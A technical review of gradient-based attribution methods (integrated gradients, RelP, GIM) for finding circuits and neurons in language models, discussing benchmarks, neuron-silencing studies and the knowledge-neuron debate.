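For connections, IG does clearly better in Qwen-2.5, but the plain gradient has the best average in Llama 3.1, though the difference between it and IG-inputs there is too small to rely on. On a private test set, Mueller and colleagues found Llama averages of 0.11 for the plain gradient and 0.10 for IG-inputs. Most of the change came from the easy science questions, on which the plain gradient's CMD rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

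The poor result for IG-activations in Llama 3.1 is more consistent. On the public test set, the method had a CMD of 0.30 on the easy science questions and 0.37 on the challenge set, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for the plain gradient. Its private scores were nearly the same, at 0.30 and 0.38. IG-activations also required the most computation of the three, since it repeats its five steps for every layer.

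IG-inputs did much better on CPR, where higher scores are better. It beat the plain gradient on all 11 model-task combinations in the public test set and on nine of 11 in the private one. For Llama 3.1, the average CPR on the public set was 1.23 for IG-inputs, 0.94 for IG-activations and 0.80 for the plain gradient. IG-inputs therefore seems better at finding connections that help the model reach the answer, even where CMD shows no advantage.

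CMD gives small circuits so little weight that it could also miss a failure like the one Hanna and colleagues found on the verb task, where the plain gradient's circuits were useless until they contained about 3% of the model's connections.

In one of the benchmark's tests, the correct circuit is known because Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right name using a circuit they had specified. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. IG-activations scored 81%, the plain gradient 73% and IG-inputs 71%. Exact patching scored 28%, below the 44% for random scores. Success at recovering this circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates patching effects accurately.

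### Silencing individual neurons

The neuron-level studies start from gradient times activation. Onami and colleagues ranked neurons for seven tasks in each of seven models, set the top 0.5% to zero, and compared the result with silencing the same number of random neurons. Three tasks were legal, and the others covered mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. These are some of the accuracies:

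| Model and task | Unaltered | Top neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese law | 68.4% | 0.1% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 66.9% | 0.02% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese law | 25.0% | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical reasoning | 11.2% | 23.1% | 38.9% |

The top-ranked neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the damage from silencing them may have little to do with law or medicine. Accuracy near zero on multiple-choice questions is far below chance, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Problems with the answer format could also explain why silencing random neurons sometimes raised accuracy. In both Qwen3 models, silencing the top neurons for one task also brought accuracy on nearly every other task close to zero.

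Some of the silenced units were not neurons in the sense used here. Onami and colleagues give 5,570 units as the top 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, which implies about 1.1 million in total, but the model has only 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Counting the two inputs to each gated neuron separately and adding the coordinates of the attention queries, keys and values gives that total.

The study did not include IG, and silencing this many units could hardly have distinguished IG from the plain gradient, because two quite different rankings might both bring accuracy to zero. Smaller sets would be more informative. In tests of different set sizes, silencing up to about 100 units made little difference, and accuracy fell as the number rose from about 100 to 1,000.

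Yamamoto and colleagues used stricter controls to look for neurons that support cultural knowledge in six models. They scored neurons on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries, then subtracted each neuron's score on the same prompts with the question removed. This filters out neurons that only help the model choose among lettered answers. They also dropped neurons that scored highly on reading exercises whose answer was the name of a country. For the final test, they used questions about education, family and holidays, along with other cultural benchmarks.

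Silencing the remaining units, less than 1% of the total, lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30%, while scores on general language tasks hardly changed. This is stronger evidence of a specific effect than a fall to zero on every task. But the units were selected partly by the subtraction and filtering, so the result does not test gradient times activation alone. The main comparison was with random units, averaged over ten draws, not with units chosen by IG.

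How they weight prompts also affects which units they find. They multiply each prompt's score by the probability of the correct answer, but the gradient is already proportional to that probability, so the score scales with its square. If two prompts have the same gradient of log probability, one where the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 counts 81 times as much as one where it has a probability of 0.1.

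Song and colleagues' experiment on Phi-2, described earlier, compared the two estimates on feed-forward neurons and found little difference. But it removed thousands of neurons at once, so it doesn't show which estimate better predicts the effect of removing one.

### When integration is worth its cost

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward passes for each pair of prompts. Averaging the gradients on both prompts takes the equivalent of six, and IG-inputs with five steps takes 16. IG-activations uses five steps for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which takes the equivalent of about 480 forward passes.

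The second gradient is the easiest addition to justify. It increases the compute needed for attribution patching by half, and in GPT-2 small it did as well as five-step IG on five of six tasks. Additional steps are more likely to be worthwhile when the metric is flat on both prompts, or when underrating a few components could ruin a small circuit. The benchmark's results make the extra compute for IG-activations hard to justify in large models, though Marks and colleagues found that the method helped in the early layers of a very small one.

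For single neurons, the extra compute that integration needs could instead be used to measure removal effects directly. The 12 additional forward passes for IG-inputs would be enough to measure the 12 highest-ranked neurons, and the compute for IG-activations would be enough to measure more than 470. These measurements would be exact for the chosen replacement, whereas IG on a shared path gives each neuron only a share of a joint effect. Integration is better for finding important neurons that the gradient ranks too low for anyone to measure, because it rescores every neuron.

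## Can a corrected backward pass replace integration?

Like the plain gradient, a third kind of estimate uses a single backward pass, but it changes how the gradient flows through the operations where the local slope is most misleading. The best-known version, RelP, found better sets of feed-forward neurons than integrated gradients (IG) in a direct test on Llama 3.1 8B, but did no better than the plain gradient on the main benchmark. These modified gradients are useful for choosing neurons to test, but they don't estimate the local slope or, in general, the effect of removing one neuron.

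### What RelP changes

RelP is short for relevance patching. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of explaining neural networks that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach independently. The forward pass stays as it is. During the backward pass, the program freezes certain quantities, meaning that it treats them as constants. This gives a modified gradient $\rho_i$ for each neuron, and the score is

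$$\mathrm{RelP}_i = (a_i - b_i)\,\rho_i$$

where $b_i$ is zero or the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt.

The first frozen quantity is the divisor in normalization. Doubling the whole residual stream doesn't change the normalized stream, so the gradient-times-activation scores of the residual stream's coordinates add up to zero, however large the output is. Suppose a toy model divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and outputs the first coordinate, 0.6. Gradient times activation gives the two inputs scores of 0.384 and −0.384. With the divisor frozen at 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. But setting the second input to zero would raise the output by 0.4, to 1. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.384, while the frozen version predicts no change.

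RelP also freezes part of the nonlinearity. Swish multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, and RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ constant, so the slope becomes $\sigma(z)$. Because Swish is zero at zero, this is also its average slope between 0 and $z$, which is what IG would compute for Swish alone with a baseline of zero. In the earlier example, where a neuron has a gate input of −2 and another input of 3, setting the gate input to zero raises the activation by 0.72, but the local slope predicted a fall of 0.54. The frozen slope, 0.119, predicts the rise exactly. A neuron's RelP score uses its value after the nonlinearity, so freezing affects the score only where the signal passes through neurons in later layers.

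The attention rule freezes the attention weights, so the gradient flows only through the information that attention copies. This avoids the tiny slopes of a saturated softmax, but it also ignores any effect a neuron has on where later blocks attend. A neuron that affects the answer only through this effect gets a score of zero. Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments. Arora and colleagues did, so results reported as RelP come from different procedures.

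### Why RelP halves the gradient at a product

Freezing $\sigma(z)$ doesn't make a gated block linear, because the block still multiplies two inputs that both depend on the residual stream $x$. Write $p = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $q = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ for these inputs and $s$ for the frozen factor, so that the activation is $a = s\,p\,q$. Multiplying each coordinate of $x$ by its gradient and adding up the results gives

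$$\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j} = s\,q\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x) + s\,p\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x) = s\,q\,p + s\,p\,q = 2a$$

The product rule counts the activation $a$ once through each input. With a gate input of 2 and another input of −3, the activation is −5.3, but the scores add up to −10.6. The total doubles again at each gated block along a path. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each such product, which brings the sum back to $a$.

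This restores the completeness axiom, because the remaining operations are linear once the program has frozen their other factors. If a linear layer computes $y = Wx$ and the gradient at $y$ is $g$, the gradient at $x$ is $W^\top g$, and

$$\sum_j x_j (W^\top g)_j = \sum_k g_k \sum_j W_{kj}x_j = \sum_k g_k y_k$$

The total score is therefore the same below the layer as above it. This holds at every step, so the scores at any level of the model add up to the metric, provided that they include the residual stream, the metric is a sum or difference of logits, and the model has no constant terms. Arora and colleagues prove this result for blocks like those in Llama 3.1. It applies to a baseline of zero. If the baseline is a contrasting prompt, the frozen factors still come from the original prompt, so the scores need not add up to the difference in the metric between the two prompts.

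The half rule is also what IG gives for a product. If $p$ and $q$ rise together from zero, the score for $p$ is

$$p\int_0^1 \alpha q\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\,pq$$

and $q$ gets the same. For this one operation, halving does the work of integration without any extra steps. It also has the same drawback as IG on a shared path, which is that the score is a share of a joint effect. Suppose an earlier component supplies 10% of both $p$ and $q$. Removing it multiplies the product by 0.9 × 0.9, a fall of 19%. The plain gradient predicts 20% and the half rule 10%. If the component supplies 10% of $p$ and nothing to $q$, the true fall is 10%, which the plain gradient gets exactly right, while the half rule predicts 5%. One neuron usually supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so halving tends to make the estimate of its individual effect through a gated block worse.

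### Agreement with activation patching

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The task was to choose the right name, and the metric was a logit difference. They used the half rule only for the Qwen2 and Gemma models, since GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates. These are the Pearson correlations with the exact effects, with the plain gradient first and RelP second:

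| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
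| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and its lead was largest for feed-forward outputs. In GPT-2 and Pythia, freezing the normalization and the nonlinearity raised those correlations to about 0.95 or higher. RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

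These figures are for whole block outputs, not single neurons, since the researchers added up the scores of all the coordinates at each token position. Patching one neuron is a much smaller change, so the plain gradient's correlation with single-neuron effects could be much higher than 0.01 in GPT-2 large. A few badly estimated positions can also greatly lower a Pearson correlation. In GPT-2 small, the plain gradient was especially unreliable in the first feed-forward block.

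### The test on neurons

The strongest evidence for using RelP on neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested it on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In each of four tasks, the model has to prefer the right verb form after openings that range across the tasks from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each task, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, built circuits from the highest-scoring neurons, and tested the circuits on 40 held-out pairs using mean ablation. RelP took one backward pass, compared with ten for IG.

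With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. For a five-token sentence, that is about 200 out of more than two million combinations of neuron and position. IG needed more neurons to do as well. RelP also did better than IG when the researchers scored neurons without contrasting sentences, using a baseline of zero, and when they ablated neurons to zero instead of to the average.

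The 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the test ablates only feed-forward neurons and leaves the attention heads running. The result also covers only one simple kind of grammar. The comparison doesn't show that RelP improves on the plain gradient, because the researchers didn't include the plain gradient. They compared RelP with IG-activations, a version of IG that the plain gradient also beat in this model on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

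RelP also did better than IG at finding connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections. They got the best results when they stopped the gradient at the feed-forward blocks in between, so that each score covered only the direct effect of one neuron on another. Keeping about 100,000 connections then gave a faithfulness above 80%.

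### RelP on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark, but its average CMD (lower is better) in Llama 3.1 is 0.08, the same as the plain gradient's:

| Task | Plain gradient | IG-inputs | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour of an object | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
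| Challenging science questions | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

RelP has a clear lead only on the challenging science questions, and it does worst of the three on the easy ones. Its scores also come from whichever variant of the method performed best, which gives it a slight advantage. The paper doesn't report CPR, the benchmark's other score.

The benchmark doesn't score feed-forward neurons, so its results can't show whether a corrected backward pass can replace integration for them. Researchers sometimes overlook this gap. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks feed-forward neurons by plain attribution patching and cites the method's near-best benchmark performance as confirmation that the method approximates exact interventions well.

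### GIM and the softmax gradient

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) keeps the gradient through the attention weights but changes its size. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* is the latest account of the method. GIM mainly targets self-repair in attention, where one position makes up for the loss of another because both carry similar information.

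If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the sensitivity of the output to that weight, the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to the attention score $e_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

Suppose three positions have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and sensitivities of 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions carry the same information, so the difference between them is zero and only the third contributes to the gradient of the first score, which is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Lowering the first score alone would have little effect, but lowering the first two together could shift attention to the third position.

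GIM recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with all the scores divided by a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, which raises the product of the first and third from 0.005 to 0.031. Edin and colleagues found this correction by experiment and chose the temperature from results with Gemma-2 2B on two datasets. The corrected gradient came closer than the standard gradient to the effect of ablating the two largest scores together. GIM also freezes the normalization divisor and halves the gradient at three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the two inputs of a gated block.

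On the benchmark's public test set, the averages over 11 combinations of model and task were:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM beat both versions of IG on CPR in all 11 combinations, using about as much computation as attribution patching. A CPR above 2 requires circuits that leave out components that hurt the answer, so GIM seems good at telling helpful components from harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 alone, its average CPR of 1.66 is again the highest of the four, but its CMD of 0.11 is slightly worse than the plain gradient's.

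The softmax correction may not be the main reason for these gains. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's changes one at a time in a different test, which scores prompt tokens and measures how much the output falls when the highest-scoring tokens are missing. The average fall across their six datasets and five models was 0.67 with all three changes, 0.66 without the softmax correction, 0.55 without the frozen divisor, and 0.36 without the halving. They expect improvements on tokens to carry over to circuits but did not repeat this comparison there.

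In tests on one layer at a time in three small models, GIM did much better than IG in the early layers but slightly worse in the middle and late ones.

The researchers point out two reasons for caution with individual components. Dividing by two is too coarse when a component affects one input of a product more than the other. The softmax correction also assumes that a change affects all the interchangeable positions together. If removing a neuron lowers the attention score of only one of those positions, the plain gradient's small value is correct.

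### Is it still a gradient of the model?

The obvious objection to RelP is that its modified gradient is not the derivative of the model that produced the answer, so a RelP score can't be read as a local slope. If a neuron's activation shifted slightly, the output should change at the rate given by the plain gradient, which could differ from the RelP score even in sign.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested several modified backward passes on image classifiers and found that most of the resulting explanations barely depended on the network's last layers. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same explanation for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. That version passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices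 turns almost any starting vector toward the same direction, so the last layer's distinction between cat and dog has no visible effect on the explanation.

This criticism doesn't apply directly to RelP. For linear layers, Jafari and colleagues use the basic rule, which keeps negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues note that in simple ReLU networks this rule is the same as gradient times input and does not have the problem. They did not study transformers, but it would be easy to repeat their check on one by replacing the weights of the last layers with random numbers and seeing whether the neuron scores change.

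The main reply to the objection is that researchers use the modified model only to choose neurons, then test them in the original. Arora and colleagues ran all their final evaluations on the unmodified model. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao and colleagues describe RelP as a way to generate hypotheses. They ranked neurons in Pythia-1B on 400 pairs of sentences, then intervened on the top-ranked neurons in 192 other pairs. At one point in training, about 21 of the model's 131,072 neurons were enough to pass two tests at the subject's position. Setting them to their average activations removed at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in their values from the other sentence in the pair moved the preference at least halfway to the other verb. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the RelP scores were accurate.

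The reply works only for neurons on the shortlist. As with any gradient-based filter, later tests can't recover a neuron that RelP missed, such as one that acts through frozen attention weights. A successful ablation also doesn't show that another method would have picked the same neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani extracted circuits with both IG and RelP for six tasks in five models. Ablating the neuron circuits usually did more damage than ablating random neurons. But of all the neurons in the two methods' circuits for the same task, only 16% were in both. If the two circuits were equal in size, each would share about 28% of its neurons with the other.

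## Do high-scoring neurons store what they are said to store?

An attribution score can estimate a neuron's effect accurately without showing what the neuron does. The best-known case is the theory that language models store facts in "knowledge neurons", which researchers found with integrated gradients (IG). Silencing these neurons makes the right answer less likely in BERT. But the same search finds neurons for grammar too, and silencing the neurons it finds rarely changes the model's choice. In one layer of GPT-2, silencing the top-scoring neurons usually made the right answer more likely.

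### Effect and storage

A neuron's score depends only on how its activation affects the rest of the model, regardless of what caused that activation. Suppose that in one model, a neuron responds to "capital" and "Japan" together and raises the logit of "Tokyo". In another, attention has already brought information about Tokyo to the last position, and a neuron only strengthens it. If zeroing either neuron lowers the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.25, exact one-neuron IG is 0.25 for both, even though only the first neuron stores part of the link between Japan and Tokyo. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as which prompts activate each neuron and whether silencing it impairs recall of other facts.

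### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues collected some of this evidence with 27,738 facts, each phrased in about nine ways. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. To remove neurons that respond to particular wordings, they then kept only those that passed this test on enough of a fact's phrasings. They set this threshold at about 70%, adjusting it for each relation, such as "capital of", until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The overall average was 4.13.

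Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.80 to 0.57. When the researchers instead chose neurons by the size of their activations, each intervention lowered the probability by less than 2%.

The neurons also seemed fairly specific. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, while two with the same relation shared 1.23, which suggests that some of the neurons belong to the relation and not to the individual fact. The neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on web texts with both the subject and the answer, and 0.02 on texts with only the subject. But the researchers masked the answer in the first set of texts and random words in the second, so a neuron that responds whenever BERT is about to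 predict a city could produce the same difference.

The replication *knowledge neurons* found similar effects in another version of BERT-base, although suppression damaged unrelated facts slightly more than in the original study. Its author suspects that some of the supposedly unrelated prompts expressed the same fact.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents the word) and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is weak evidence of storage, because writing a word that strongly into any active neuron should make the word more likely. Most BERT neurons are nearly inactive on a given prompt, so neurons with equally large activations would be a better control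 than random ones.

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses the method to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make a model less biased.

### The same search finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the search on phrases such as "this student" and "these students". They tested 283 combinations of determiner and noun, each in 1,000 sentences. The search selected one BERT neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It selected another neuron for every combination with "these" or "those". It never selected either neuron for the opposite grammatical number.

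Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including some, such as "several", that the researchers had not used in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which has no grammatical number but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

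These interventions rarely changed which word the model gave the higher probability. In the task with the largest change, the share of sentences where BERT gave the correct determiner the higher probability fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

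Dai and colleagues' results are compatible with these figures, since "Tokyo" is still the model's answer if its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.57. The small number of changed answers shows that a few neurons do not determine the answer alone, but they could still hold part of the fact. Removing four neurons would also have a small effect if the model spread the fact over hundreds. Whether patterns of word use count as knowledge is partly a question of definition.

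Niu and colleagues also argue that a model that knows a fact should apply it consistently. They used another editing method, ROME, to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model still continued "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". ROME does not choose neurons by IG, so this result concerns editing feed-forward blocks in general, not high-scoring neurons.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers better evidence that single neurons can give access to facts. It looked for neurons that respond consistently to a particular person or thing across many prompts. For many entities in Qwen2.5-7B, activating the matching neuron at a placeholder word restored the model's access to facts about that entity. Activating another entity's neuron worked less well. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron may only identify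 the entity, while later layers supply the facts.

### The same neurons for different facts

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons. He listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 prompts about facts. Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the lists, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". He concludes that these neurons help determine how the block processes a token, which he calls routing, rather than storing facts.

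The eight neurons take up six to eight places on an average list. The other 12 to 14 places could include neurons specific to a fact, but the paper does not report how much they vary from prompt to prompt. Three of the eight are also among the seven "default-ON" neurons that Balogh had identified in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), and are active on 79% to 88% of tokens. IG with a zero baseline multiplies the average gradient by the activation, so neurons that are active on most tokens can easily score highly on many prompts.

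Dai and colleagues' filter would not remove neurons that score highly on every prompt, because those neurons also score highly on every phrasing of one fact. Removing them requires a comparison with prompts about other facts, which *knowledge neurons* lists as a future addition. In BERT, the neurons found for different relations overlap little, which suggests that few of these neurons passed the filter.

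Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts (by up to 24.3 points), hardly changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one. He explains that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so removing them lets information from attention determine the answer.

For similar prompts, a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but it covers only one layer of a small, old model. Balogh found no comparable routing structure in GPT-2 small's other layers. He expects to find it in the last block of larger models but has not tested this. Even if he is right about the last block, GPT-2 could store facts in its middle layers, where earlier research found that feed-forward blocks promote correct answers. BERT also works differently, since it can use the words on both sides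 of a gap, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

### How removing helpful neurons can help

Balogh's result is compatible with the identity between one-neuron IG and zero ablation. If a neuron has a positive exact score for the answer's probability, zeroing that neuron alone must lower the probability, but zeroing 20 such neurons together can still raise it.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "Paris", "the" and "a", and two neurons in its last block affect their logits. Each neuron lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.5. The first also raises "the" by 2 and lowers "a" by 2, while the second lowers "the" and raises "a" by the same amount.

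| Active neurons | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "the" | Logit of "a" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| First only | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0.18 |
| Second only | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Each neuron has a one-neuron IG score of 0.15, which matches the fall in the probability of "Paris" when only that neuron is removed. Removing both raises the probability by 0.24, because neither neuron is left to push "the" or "a" far above "Paris". Dai and colleagues listed interactions between knowledge neurons as an open question.

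Another possible explanation is that Balogh's scores come from a path on which all the neurons in a layer change together. Suppose one neuron raises the logit of "Paris" from 0 to 1 and that of "the" from 0 to 1.3, while a second neuron lowers the logit of a third word from 3 to −3. Zeroing the first neuron raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.42 to 0.49. But if both neurons rise together from zero, the first gets a positive score of 0.02. Early on that path, the third word is the main competitor, and the first neuron raises the probability of "Paris" at its expense. Later, the main competitor is "the", and the neuron lowers the probability of "Paris" because it raises the logit of "the" more.

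The way Balogh ranked the neurons could also explain the result. If he ranked them by absolute score, the lists would include neurons that lower the answer's probability, and removing those should raise it. The same could happen if he measured the answer's logit, since a neuron can raise that logit but raise another word's even more. Balogh made a separate list for each prompt, so the cause is unlikely to be averaging scores over many prompts, which could select neurons that usually help but may hurt on a particular prompt.

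*Darkness Visible* does not state whether the integration path changes one neuron or the whole layer, or whether the ranking uses signed scores. Zeroing the 20 neurons on each list one at a time would take only 400 altered runs. If most of these runs lowered the probability, interactions between neurons would have to explain the rise. If most raised it, the lists would not consist mainly of neurons with positive one-neuron scores.

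### Influential neurons that cause mistakes

A neuron can support the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, use IG to find neurons that raise the logit of the token the model rates highest. Working with values at the gate, they average the scores over ten examples and zero the top-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer. They choose the layer and percentage that give the highest accuracy on the same ten examples.

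The method raised test accuracy in all 18 combinations of three models and six tasks, by 0.6 to 10.3 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 75.2% to 82.4%. The gains on new questions show that the method did more than fit the ten examples.

The IG score identifies these neurons as influential but does not by itself show that they are harmful. The search over layers then finds a place where removing them improves accuracy. That search requires the correct answers to the ten examples, but computing the scores does not. The method can also remove a large part of a layer. In a test of different percentages, Llama 3.1 8B did best on the yes-or-no questions with 35% of the layer's neurons (about 5,000) removed.

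Ali and colleagues believe that the neurons implement shortcuts, superficial patterns that worked in the training data but not on the new task. A simpler possibility for the yes-or-no questions is that the model answered "yes" too often and pruning reduced this bias. Comparing the method with simply adjusting the probabilities of the two answers would help test this.

The control with random neurons is also puzzling, because removing them left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in 12 of the 18 combinations. Removing even 5% of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B takes out more than 700 neurons, which would normally change at least a few answers out of thousands. The control may therefore have been much milder than the method it was meant to match.

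### Why positive scores are only half the picture

Ranking neurons by positive scores alone leaves out those that work against the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that neurons have a polarity, meaning that raising some neurons' activations makes a given token more likely, while raising others' makes it less likely. Suppose a layer has ten neurons with an IG score of 0.05 each and nine with −0.05. If the path moves the whole layer, the layer adds the sum of all these scores, 0.05, to the answer's probability. Counting only the positive scores would give 0.50. A list of helpful neurons also leaves out the ones to silence to make the answer more likely.

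Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, select neurons from both ends of the ranking. They call the 100 neurons with the highest IG scores for the correct option good and the 100 with the lowest scores bad. To lower accuracy, they silence good neurons or double the activations of bad ones. To raise it, they do the reverse. They selected neurons from five examples per task and tested them on 100 other questions, each with its options in three different orders. These are the average relative changes in accuracy over four language tasks, with 100 neurons altered each time:

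| Model and aim | Good neurons | Bad neurons | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, lower accuracy | −42% | −45% | −51% |
| Llama2-7B, raise accuracy | +14% | +11% | +17% |
| Baichuan 2-7B, lower accuracy | −46% | −29% | −54% |
| Baichuan 2-7B, raise accuracy | +19% | +19% | +23% |
| Llama2-13B, lower accuracy | −23% | −26% | −33% |
| Llama2-13B, raise accuracy | +8% | +4% | +9% |

Bad neurons alone often had about as much effect as good ones, so a ranking that ignores negative scores misses many useful neurons. The advantage of mixing the two groups is less informative, because Li and colleagues tried 11 proportions of good to bad neurons, including all good and all bad, and reported the best result. A mixture chosen this way will nearly always do at least as well as either group alone.

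The output metric also affects which neurons seem good. Li and colleagues compute the correct option's probability relative to the three wrong options, while an earlier method computes it relative to the whole vocabulary. They compared the two methods on 300 question versions about types of names. Strengthening the earlier method's neurons raised the probability of the correct option by 139% on average, but also raised the wrong options by 106%. Many of these neurons probably help the model answer with any letter, whether or not it is correct. Strengthening the good neurons from Li and colleagues' method raised the correct option by 155% and lowered the wrong ones by 23%.

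"Good" and "bad" describe a neuron's effect on one task. In Llama2-7B, adjusting neurons to improve sentiment classification raised accuracy on that task by 10.7% but lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by 11.8%. Adjusting neurons to improve commonsense answers raised accuracy on those questions by 10.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%.
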